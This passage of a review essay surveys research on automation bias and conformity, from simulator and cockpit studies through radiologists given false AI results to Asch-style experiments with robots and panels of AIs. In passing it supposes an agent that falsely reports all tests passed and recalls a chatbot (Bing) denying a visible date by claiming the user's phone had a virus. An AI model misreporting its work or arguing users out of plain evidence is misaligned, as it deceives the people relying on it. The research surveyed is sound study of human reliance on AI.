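Eleven people are too few to establish how common each cause is. The overall rate of error also varied a lot between experiments. In the first, 43% of students with an aid accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 20% in the second among those who had not already seen the aid fail. Manzey and colleagues cite similar earlier experiments in which the rate ranged from 21% to 75%.

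Still, the results suggest that these students rarely made a deliberate choice to trust the aid over the readings. Hardly any of those who accepted its diagnosis in the second experiment seem to have noticed that the readings conflicted with it. A student who did notice might have had an argument for deferring to the aid, because in the first experiment it diagnosed 18 of 19 faults (95%) correctly, while students working without it diagnosed about 91% of comparable faults correctly.

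The readings were also unambiguous to anyone with the training. Medical images are often ambiguous, so the pathologists who gave up their own estimates of tumor cells may have been doing something quite different from these students.

### Remembering what the readings did not show

Three of the four students who looked without seeing reported that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, when it had been much lower. The aid's wrong diagnosis implied a standard flow. The students may never have taken in the real value and assumed the one that fitted the diagnosis, or they may have read it correctly and then misremembered it after accepting the diagnosis. The students answered questions right after the decision, but their answers can't show which happened.

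Pilots have made similar mistakes about what they saw. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerized displays fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When describing how they made their decisions, the pilots were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (2009), Mosier explains that they recalled several indicators confirming an engine fire, none of which had appeared, and used them to justify shutting the engine down. Mosier calls this phantom memory and reports that it also occurred in a study published in 2001.

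The pilots gave these accounts after they had acted. They may have believed at the time that they saw the indicators, or they may have filled them in later to make sense of their decision. Either way, a pilot's sincere statement that the other instruments agreed is weak evidence that they did, and an investigator would need a recording of the displays to check it.

Mosier suggests that experience can make the problem worse, because pilots learn what to expect and may then see that instead of what is there. An experienced pilot knows which other signs usually accompany an engine fire, and so may see signs that are absent. If Mosier is right, studies of beginners, who haven't learned these patterns, could underestimate this kind of error.

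The pilots remembered something that was absent, whereas a false denial would have to make people forget or doubt something that was present. The students' error with the nitrogen readings is closer to that, because they remembered an abnormal value as normal. In both cases, the false memory matched what the automated system had indicated.

### What makes people check

In a test described in Skitka's report, 144 students did the flight task either alone or in pairs, and those in pairs made about as many errors as those working alone. Across all conditions, students followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong directives and missed 1.85 of six unannounced events. The second crew member also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so the result doesn't show how well a second person would do if their only job were to watch the gauges.

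The same study tested reminders and training. Adding the word "Verify" to each directive made no difference. Students told that they must check each directive did not make significantly fewer errors than students told that they could. Only training that explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them helped. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events as the others. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in their article on the study in an aviation psychology journal.

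The difference between the two kinds of error makes sense because a wrong directive gives a trained person something to check at a particular moment. When the aid is silent, nothing prompts a check, so the person has to watch all the instruments all the time.

In the 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues made pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. However, pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Mosier takes this as a sign that accountability encourages careful analysis. But careful pilots may also be more likely to feel accountable, in which case trying to create the feeling would achieve little.

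People also check less when checking takes more work. In the first life-support experiment, students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings could test a diagnosis, but 91.1% when they also had to adjust the system and watch how it responded. Students whose aid made repairs for them were the most likely to skip these adjustments, perhaps because they never had to operate the controls after accepting a diagnosis.

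Time pressure has a similar effect. Mosier describes a 2007 study in which pilots diagnosed problems, sometimes from indicators that contradicted each other. The pilots took longer and checked more information when the indicators conflicted. When they had to hurry, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses, and conflicting indicators made the effect of hurrying worse.

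Nearly everyone in the simulator experiments had little attention to spare. The students running the life-support system also had to record carbon dioxide levels every minute and click on an icon about twice a minute. These experiments may therefore overstate how often a person with nothing else to do would miss a conflict. Someone comparing a chatbot's answer with a single photograph has a much easier task than the students did, but a programmer supervising several software agents at once is in a more similar position.

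### Trust that rises slowly and falls fast

Seeing the aid fail had a larger effect than being warned that it could. Every student in the second life-support experiment was told that the aid was imperfect, and half also saw it give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of the 44 students who had seen the earlier failure accepted it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not.

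*Misuse of automation*, an earlier paper on the same experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, explains such effects with two feedback loops. In the first, correct advice increases people's trust in the aid, so they put less effort into checking it. Because the aid is usually right, the missed checks have no bad consequences, which encourages people to check even less. In the second, a failure reduces trust and makes people check more. The researchers expected the second loop to be much stronger.

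To test this, they asked students to rate their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before each half-hour block and at the end. Two groups worked through four blocks, with 20 correct diagnoses before the final failure. In the group with no early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks, then dropped to slightly below its starting level after the failure at the end. In the group that saw an early failure, trust fell sharply and was still low after five correct diagnoses. Trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover from the one mistake, and it never reached the other group's level. The second failure lowered it again, though by less than the first.

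Students who saw the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings over the session, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the gap did not close as their trust recovered. An experimenter who measured only trust would have missed this and might have concluded that the lesson was wearing off.

The evidence for the first loop is weaker. Trust rose with correct advice, but the share of necessary readings that students opened did not fall significantly over the session. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to accept the wrong one than students who had seen only five. Two hours may be too short for carelessness to develop. Manzey and colleagues point out that these effects usually take months or years in real workplaces.

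The second loop can work only if people find out that the aid was wrong. In the life-support simulation, they always found out, because the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair. People who use AI systems often get no such signal. If an agent falsely reports that all tests passed and the user believes it, the user counts the task as another success for the agent until the fault shows up some other way.

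## Experiments with clinicians reading images

These experiments are the closest that research has come to an AI denying something visible, because a radiologist who receives a wrong AI result still has the scan on the screen and can look at it again. But a lesion on a scan is harder to see than a date on a phone. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) describes a study in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules without AI. About 83% of them failed to notice a picture of a gorilla, 48 times larger than the average nodule, that the researchers had put into the last scan. So a clinician who agrees with an AI that wrongly denies a lesion may have seen the lesion and changed their mind, or may never have seen it.

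### Wrong categories

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They used BI-RADS categories, where 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 is borderline, and 4 and 5 suggest cancer. The suggested category was right for all of the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

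Radiologists at every level of experience did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, an average inexperienced reader got two or three right, and an average very experienced reader got five or six.

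Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so these figures compare right advice with wrong advice and don't show how the radiologists would have done alone. If inexperienced readers would have graded 60% correctly without help, for example, about a third of their 60-point gap would be the benefit of right suggestions and the rest would be harm from wrong ones.

A category is also easier to change than a judgment that a lesion exists. Two radiologists can see the same mass, describe it in the same words and still disagree about whether it belongs in category 3 or 4. A radiologist who moves from 4 to 3 after seeing the suggestion has reinterpreted the mass without doubting that it is there. Some category changes also matter little to the patient. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a study of trainee radiologists, scored categories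 1 and 2 as equivalent because both are benign. Dratsch and colleagues showed that advice can strongly influence how radiologists interpret an image, but their results can't show how often a radiologist would give up a lesion they had plainly seen.

### When the software marks nothing

Older software for mammograms marked areas that might contain cancer instead of suggesting categories, and a mammogram without marks implied there was nothing to find. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) tested what happens when the software misses a cancer. Twenty British film readers, who had all used the software in an earlier trial, judged 60 cases and decided which women to recall for further tests. Thirty of the women had cancer. The software had left nine of the cancer cases unmarked and put marks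 only in the wrong places on another 11.

The readers did so badly that the researchers suspected the cases were unusually hard, so they gave the same films to 19 other readers without the software. Those readers recalled 46% of the unmarked cancers, while readers with the software recalled 21%. For cancers with marks only in the wrong places, the figures were 66% without the software and 53% with it. Six experienced readers then reviewed all the cancers, and the researchers concluded from their comments that six of the cancers were probably impossible to see on the films. Excluding those cancers, the figures for unmarked cancers were 54% without the software and 33% with it.

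The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Readers with the software also recalled fewer women of every kind, including healthy women and women whose cancers it had marked correctly. Some of the difference may come from more cautious readers in the second study, but that can't easily explain all of it, since the gap was 25 percentage points for unmarked cancers and only nine for correctly marked ones.

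In the earlier trial, readers had good reason to trust the software when it marked nothing, because each set of 60 cases had only one or two unmarked cancers and 6 to 11 unmarked healthy cases. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. Nobody told the readers that the software would now miss far more cancers, and some did not notice. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the earlier trial.

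Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, repeated the comparison with a modern commercial AI system. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases alone and then again six weeks later with the AI. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. On these cases, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

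The readers also did better on healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% of them with the AI and 21% without it. The AI gave each mark a score from 0 to 100, and low scores may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy case in which the AI's three marks had scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious without the AI, but only two did with it. As in the 2004 study, though, people using the software recalled fewer women with cancer as well as fewer healthy women. All the readers worked without the AI first, so a general change between sessions in their willingness to recall women could have contributed to both results.

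### A false "normal"

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists the same 90 chest X-rays, half of them with lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart. In the first session, the radiologists read the X-rays without AI results. In the others, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of each image, and the experimenter read it aloud. The radiologists believed these results came from real AI programs, but the researchers had chosen the results themselves and had falsely labeled four X-rays with cancer "Normal" and eight healthy X-rays "Abnormal".

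The radiologists had to say whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Working alone, they failed to recommend one in an estimated 2.7% of their readings of the four cancers, so these lesions were plainly visible to nearly all of them. When the AI falsely labeled the images "Normal", the share rose to between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on the session, though the radiologists still gave the right answer in most cases. This is the closest the research comes to testing a flat denial of something people can see.

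The sessions with AI differed in ways meant to reduce the harm:

| What the radiologists were told or shown | Cancers missed after a false "Normal" | Healthy patients sent for CT after a false "Abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI result | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept in the patient's file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted afterward | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box around suspicious areas | 20.7% | 80.5% |

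Deleting the AI's results significantly reduced false alarms, but its effect on missed cancers could have been due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues think radiologists are less willing to contradict an AI when the disagreement will stay on record. If so, some of the deference was self-protection rather than a change in belief. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, because the radiologists also gave their answers aloud to the person who had just read out the AI's result.

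The radiologists missed significantly fewer cancers with the boxes, which is odd because boxes appeared only on images labeled abnormal, so none of the four cancers falsely labeled "Normal" had one. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved effort on other images and left the radiologists with more attention for these. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice may also have helped. The sample was also tiny. One of the six radiologists realized the cover story was false, and the researchers excluded that person's answers. The other five each judged four cancers, for 20 decisions per session, so the gap between 33.0% and 20.7% amounts to two or three decisions.

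### Failing to find a lesion and explaining it away

Readers can miss a cancer because they stop searching too soon or because they find it and decide it is harmless. Alberdi and colleagues thought both had probably happened in their study. Some readers may have paid less attention to unmarked films, while others may have noticed something ambiguous and taken the lack of a mark as a sign that it was benign. The makers of the software had intended it only to help readers find suspicious areas, not to help them decide whether those areas were benign.

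Taib and colleagues tracked the readers' eyes. On cancers the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the team takes this as a sign that readers searched less. But a 6% drop in fixations seems small next to a 32-point drop in sensitivity. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it, unless the missing fixations were mostly ones that would have landed on it.

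*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023) provides more direct evidence that advice can change a person's judgment of something they have already found. In one of its experiments, participants who found a cancer were more likely to call it benign when the software's marks were wrong. The same laboratory has seen this effect in some experiments but not others.

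The two kinds of error need different remedies. A reader who has not found a lesion needs to search again, and examining the image before seeing the AI's result would help. That may not be enough, however, since readers in the 2004 study were told to look at the films in the normal way first. A reader who has seen the lesion and explained it away needs a reason to trust their first impression, and a second look may only confirm the new interpretation.

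An AI that withholds uncertain predictions can also mislead clinicians. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a system that withheld some of its predictions from clinicians. When the system's prediction was wrong, clinicians were right 63% of the time alone, 53% when they saw the prediction and 62% when the system could withhold it. Withholding predictions removed most of the harm to accuracy, but it led clinicians to miss more cases of disease. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

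### What experience protects against

Experienced readers are misled much less by false alarms. Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced radiologists followed suggestions that were too high much more than very experienced ones did, with average bias scores of 4.0 and 1.2. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which had false AI warnings of an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false warnings as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

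False denials seem to be different. The readers tested by Taib and colleagues were highly experienced, yet they missed many cancers they had found alone. Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, points to this contrast in an editorial that Hall quotes. She warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good AI system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

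One likely reason for the difference is that a false alarm shows the reader where to look. In the aneurysm study, the AI flagged some harmless variations in the shape of blood vessels, and an expert who looks at the flagged spot can recognize that the variation is harmless. To refute a false "normal", the reader has to search the whole image, and expertise helps only once they look in the right place. No study has tested this explanation directly, and the evidence on experts comes from small groups reading different kinds of images.

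Radiologists can overrule an AI that misses something. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025) counted 86 cases in which most of the radiologists contradicted the AI about X-rays of children with a brittle-bone disease. The radiologists were right in 76 of these cases, including 52 in which the AI had missed a fracture. The count excludes cases in which most radiologists accepted an AI error, so it can't show how often they resisted such errors. But it shows that groups of readers often reject a false denial when they have found the evidence against it.

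### Wrong advice about written cases

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written patient cases. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

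Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given recommendations containing errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That difference is averaged over all six cases, but the advice was wrong in only three. If the errors did no harm in the other three, they lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points.

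The trial had no group without AI, so the gap includes whatever the physicians gained from good advice, as in the study by Dratsch and colleagues. The trial also does not show that the course was useless, because it had no untrained physicians for comparison, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis.

Written cases also test a different skill. The patient's symptoms and test results are written out, so anyone can check them by rereading. The hard part is working out which disease explains them. A wrong diagnosis may contradict none of the stated facts, so a physician who accepts it has reasoned poorly but has not necessarily disbelieved anything on the page. In that respect, diagnosing them is more like grading a mammogram than spotting a tumor. An AI that said a patient had no fever when the case described one would be much closer to a false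 denial, and the physicians might have caught it easily.

Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians either did not get its best answers or did not accept them. Sánchez suggests that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one, so physicians can't easily tell when to follow the model. This would explain the results of both trials, but neither tested it.

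### How much rare errors matter

One objection to these experiments is that the AI was wrong unrealistically often. In the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, its suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which Sánchez argues is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. The readings also had no consequences for patients. Sánchez concludes that the study shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening.

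*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a large study, tested an AI with a more realistic error rate. Pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with the AI's help, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%). With its help, they were right in 477 cases that they had got wrong alone. A pathologist who had been right alone adopted the AI's error in only 12 cases (0.2%).

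But the 0.2% figure is low mainly because the AI was seldom wrong. In 81 of the 120 cases, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI and gave the AI's wrong answer when using it. That leaves at most 39 cases in which the pathologist was right alone and the AI was wrong. The pathologist switched to the AI's error in 12 of them, or at least 31%, which is close to the worst result in the chest X-ray experiment. The numbers are small and not all the errors were denials, but the results suggest that realistic error rates make harmful deference rare without making people much better at resisting the AI's errors.

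People might be less likely to catch an AI's errors when they are rare. Students in the life-support simulation caught a wrong diagnosis more often if they had already seen the aid fail, and users of a very accurate system rarely see it fail. Cancer is also much rarer in real screening than in these test sets, so a "normal" result is more believable there.

The best evidence on deployed systems comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that Sánchez reviews. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were slightly less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, a difference that could be due to chance. This rate should have been higher with AI if it had led readers to overlook many cancers.

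A screening program can detect more cancers overall even if its readers miss some they would have caught without AI. If an AI misses one cancer in ten, and readers' sensitivity on those cancers falls from 71% to 39%, as it did in the study by Taib and colleagues, about three in every hundred cancers would go undetected because of the AI. In MASAI, AI support raised the share of cancers that screening caught from 73.8% to 80.5%, and a loss of that size could easily go unnoticed within such a gain.

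More skepticism does not always help, either. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes a study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women more accurately with AI support than without it. The AI alone was more accurate still. In a commentary quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, Wolfe said the radiologists could apparently have trusted the AI more.

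### Advice from a machine or a colleague

Clinicians may follow wrong advice from people as readily as wrong advice from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made physicians significantly less accurate whether or not it was labeled as coming from an AI.

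*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) found that second readers reviewing a wrong first opinion had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from an AI rather than a human colleague. The cases included a larger share of cancers than ordinary breast screening does. The readers also dismissed a few of the AI's correct warnings, and final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8%, compared with 85.0% when a human did) because the AI raised more false alarms.

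## Conformity experiments with people, robots and AI

In the early 1950s, the American psychologist Solomon Asch showed people something easy to see and arranged for everyone else in the room to deny it. Unlike doctors interpreting a faint shadow, who may be right to doubt their reading, these people had almost no reason for doubt. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment with robots and adapted it for AI.

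### One student against the room

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, describes the basic procedure. Seven to nine male college students sat in a classroom and looked at one vertical line on a card and three more on another. Each in turn said aloud which of the three matched the first. The two wrong lines were at least three quarters of an inch too long or too short, and people working alone chose one of them less than 1% of the time. Only one student was a real participant. The others were working for Asch and all gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds, most of them before the participant spoke.

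Across 123 participants, 36.8% of answers in those rounds followed the majority. About a quarter never followed it, while some did so nearly every time. Asch tried to make the majority's error so obvious that everyone would reject it, but even when the lines differed by seven inches, some participants gave the wrong answer.

Participants erred in 3.6% of rounds against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and larger groups of up to 15 had little further effect. Unanimity mattered more than size. With one ally who answered correctly, participants made only a quarter as many errors. They also erred less, in 9% of rounds, when one member of the group broke with the majority by choosing a line that was even further off. But if an ally who had been answering correctly joined the majority after six rounds, errors rose to about the level of participants who had never had an ally.

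The result for one opponent is the most relevant to a conversation with one AI. Participants had no reason to think they had better eyesight than the other student, so on the equal weight view they should have considered the two answers about equally likely to be right. They still gave the correct answer in more than 96% of rounds. They could look at the lines again, which may have convinced them they were right, but some may have reported what they saw while privately doubting it.

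Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment in Bern and analyzed the answers of 202 students. Each student sat with five people who gave a wrong answer in six of ten rounds. Students who received only a flat fee followed the majority in 33% of those rounds, ranging from 10% in one round to 47% in another. Some of the lines were close in length, so students may have yielded partly because they were unsure, although almost nobody erred when the group was right. Asch's figure is toward the high end of what others have found. Bond and Smith analyzed 44 close replications and found an average of 25%.

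### Doubting one's eyes and going along

The psychologists Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two reasons for yielding to a group. In informational influence, people yield because they think the others are probably right. In normative influence, they yield to meet the others' expectations, for example to avoid ridicule.

Asch found both when he interviewed his participants. Some of those who yielded most had quickly concluded, "I am wrong, they are right." Others thought their own answer was correct but feared that disagreeing would expose some defect in them, so they tried to blend in. Very few seem to have seen the lines differently. When Asch showed the lines again to students who had yielded often, they judged them correctly, though a handful insisted that their earlier answers had looked right at the time.

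Some participants who answered correctly had come to believe that the majority was right, but they kept reporting what they saw because they thought that was their job. Everyone who went along with the majority underestimated how often they had done so.

Deutsch and Gerard predicted that if people yield to avoid standing out, they should yield less when nobody can tell which answer is theirs. In one of Asch's variations, 14 students heard the majority's answers but wrote down their own. They erred in 12.5% of the rounds in which the majority was wrong, about a third of the usual rate. The group was small, but the drop suggests that much of the yielding depended on having to answer aloud. The remaining errors may reflect real doubt, although nearly all of the students assumed that the experimenter would compare their sheets with the others' answers.

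Franzen and Mader gave students a reason to say what they saw by paying them one Swiss franc for each correct answer, and errors fell from 33% to 25%. The students who resisted because of the payment must have been able to find the right line, so without the money they would probably have been going along with the majority or not looking carefully. The payment was too small to show that the students who still yielded believed the majority.

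Payment may increase conformity when the evidence is hard to read. In an experiment by Baron and colleagues that Franzen and Mader review, 90 people answered questions about faces and figures they had been shown, after two others had given wrong answers. Offering the best performers $20 cut conformity by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was difficult. The groups were small, but the pattern makes sense, because people who want to be accurate rely on their own eyes if they can see clearly and on other people if they can't. Urging people to be careful may therefore make them less likely to accept a false denial about a calendar but more likely to accept one about a blurred scan.

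### Robots in place of people

If people yield to a group mostly because they fear embarrassment, a group of robots should influence them less than a group of people, since few adults would worry about a robot's opinion of them. *Asch Meets HRI* (Bernotat, Jirak and colleagues, 2023) summarizes several experiments that tested this and had conflicting results.

Brandstetter and colleagues used a group of small humanoid NAO robots in a version of the line task and in a task about the past tense of verbs. Participants conformed to a group of people but not significantly to the robots. Vollmer and colleagues also used NAO robots and the line task, with about 20 participants in each condition. Adults conformed to other people but resisted the robots, while children aged seven to nine did noticeably worse when the robots gave wrong answers.

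Salomons and colleagues, by contrast, found that adults followed three MyKeepon robots in a task based on the picture game Dixit, which has no objectively right answer. Participants agreed with the robots far more often when the robots answered first than when the participants did. This influence disappeared once the robots lost credibility.

The most obvious difference is that participants in the line task could see the correct answer. But ambiguity alone can't explain the different results, because Brandstetter and colleagues included ambiguous items and still found no significant conformity to the robots. Participants may also need some reason to think the robots know the answer. In the experiment by Salomons and colleagues, participants stopped following the robots when they no longer had that reason, which suggests they had been using the robots' answers as information.

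Sasaki and Inaba (2025) suggest in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* that the amount of interaction may be another cause. Brandstetter and colleagues' robots did little more than state their answers. None of these experiments varied the task, the robots' credibility and the amount of interaction separately, so the explanation remains uncertain. Vollmer and colleagues' groups were also so small that their experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

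Later studies suggest that adults do sometimes yield to robots. Elson and colleagues had 119 young adults do Asch's line task in a simulated video call with seven NAO robots. About 48% followed the robots' wrong answers at least once, compared with about three-quarters of Asch's participants. Conformity fell sharply in the second half of the session, whereas Asch's participants had mostly kept to the pattern they began with. The young adults may have given the robots the benefit of the doubt until the errors accumulated, much as people lose trust in an automated aid that fails.

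In text chats with 480 people, Sasaki and Inaba had one AI try to persuade the participant to eat more healthily. In most conditions, a second AI took part as a fellow listener. Participants changed their attitudes more when the second AI was persuaded partway through, especially if they had chatted with it beforehand, and less when it remained unconvinced. They seem to have followed the second AI's example, but they may have been responding to the arguments, because the second AI also raised objections and then accepted the replies.

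### Counting tasks and moral dilemmas

In counting tasks used by Riva and colleagues, an AI source influenced people more than a human one did. This fits informational influence, because most people expect computers to count well, and checking a count of many objects takes more effort than comparing two lines of plainly different lengths. But it is weak evidence of how people would respond if the AI denied something obvious.

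Moral questions are a harder test of a machine's influence, because many people doubt that a machine is competent to answer them. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered alone. A second group answered in a video call with six people working for the experimenters. The third and fourth groups heard recordings of a robotic voice that they believed was an AI. One of these groups heard only the answers, and the other also heard a sentence or two of moral reasoning. In 12 of the dilemmas, the six people or the supposed AI gave answers that went against what most of the control group had chosen.

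The AI that gave reasons influenced people significantly more than the one that gave answers alone. Its influence did not differ significantly from the human majority's, but with only about 40 people in each group, this doesn't establish that the two were equally influential.

The paper's measure of conformity is also a problem. Each participant's score is their distance from a set of baseline answers, and the paper treats a smaller distance as more conformity. The average distance was 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that didn't. But the paper also says that the baseline came from the control group, who had answered without any influence, so a smaller distance would mean less conformity. The ranking holds only if the baseline was actually the answers given by the majority or the AI.

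Participants said each answer aloud and then entered an answer on a private form. The two answers differed in 56% of cases with the human majority, 2.6% with the AI that gave reasons, and 0.8% with the AI that didn't. Unlike people facing an AI, those facing the human majority often said answers they didn't believe, as some of Asch's participants had.

Venerina and colleagues conclude that those who heard the AI's reasons had really changed their minds. That is plausible, but participants filled in the form during the same session, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. The comparison also doesn't show that reasons are more persuasive when they come from an AI, because the six people gave answers without reasons and no group heard a person offer the same reasons as the AI.

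The experiment used moral dilemmas, which have no visible answer for the AI to deny. Someone who changes their mind after hearing a principle they hadn't considered may be reasoning well, and hasn't disbelieved anything they saw. Persuasive explanations can support false claims, but this experiment can't show how often people would give up a plain observation because an AI argued against it. To change the mind of someone looking at a calendar, the AI would have to explain why the calendar was wrong, as Bing tried to do by suggesting that the user's phone had a virus.

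### Several AIs at once

A user who doubts one chatbot can ask two more, and may then face a unanimous majority of AIs. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested advice from one, three or five AIs with 348 people in Japan. Participants read short profiles and predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, would commit another offense within two years, or would want a second date. They answered, read the AIs' predictions and explanations, and answered again. Each AI was right 70% of the time, compared with 64% for the participants' first answers.

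The number of AIs had little consistent effect on how much people relied on them. Agreement among the AIs mattered much more. The table shows how often participants who started with the right answer kept it when the AI, or most of a panel of three AIs, was wrong.

| What participants predicted | One AI | Three AIs that disagreed | Three AIs that all agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 49% | 60% | 21% |
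| Reoffending | 73% | 75% | 42% |
| Second date | 56% | 65% | 32% |

Unanimous panels also helped people who had started with the wrong answer. On the income task, these participants switched to the AIs' correct answer 90% of the time when all three agreed, but 46% of the time when one dissented. Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, since the AIs were more accurate when they agreed.

The experimenters did not choose when the AIs would agree. The AIs probably agreed more often when most of the clues in a profile pointed the same way. If those clues were misleading, participants who had guessed correctly may have been less sure from the start. Some of the gap between the last two columns may therefore reflect differences between the profiles.

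Results from the panels of five AIs resemble those of Asch's experiments with an ally. On the reoffending task, participants who disagreed with the panel's majority switched to its answer 67% of the time when all five AIs agreed and 38% when one dissented. On the dating task, the figures were 65% and 42%. But dissent made people less likely to follow advice whether it was good or bad. When the AIs split three to two, participants' final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

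Social pressure seems to have played only a small part. In questionnaires, participants' average ratings of the pressure they felt from the AI ranged from 1.1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. A few described repeated agreement as pressure, and Asch's interviews show that people can underestimate such effects. But giving the AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone did not significantly change how much people relied on them. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that participants took the AIs' agreement as a sign of accuracy and also felt some social pressure.

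As with the matching answers from Grok and Le Chat, the value of such agreement depends on how independent the AIs are. The AIs in this experiment were small statistical models trained on the same 500 cases, and one language model wrote all their explanations.

### Majority, expert or instrument

A single AI adviser has little in common with a majority, because it is one voice and most users read its answers in private. One participant who heard bare answers from the AI in the moral dilemmas said, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." Other people can still create pressure to agree with an AI. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment may have felt this pressure when the AI's results stayed on file.

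An AI that gives only a verdict is more like a measuring instrument. People disregard an instrument they think is faulty, and several participants who heard the AI's moral answers without explanations said they disagreed because the AI was not fully trained. But a gauge measures only one thing, so its past accuracy is a better guide to its next reading than a chatbot's is to its next answer.

The machines in these experiments are best compared to human experts. They had more influence when they gave reasons, when the task seemed suited to a computer and when people had no clear answer of their own, and less when they lost credibility. People treat human experts in much the same way, and few would believe an expert who told them that a long line was short. A single AI that falsely denied something equally plain would therefore probably persuade few people. This prediction is largely untested,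 and one result counts against it. Bernotat and colleagues report that adults in a study by Qin and colleagues showed some tendency to conform even when only one robot was present. An AI may also have more influence once people can no longer see the evidence, just as one witness's account can change what another remembers.

Comparing a chatbot to a doctor can mislead people, because a doctor who reports on a scan has normally looked at it, while a chatbot may never have received the image.

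## Experiments on eyewitness memory

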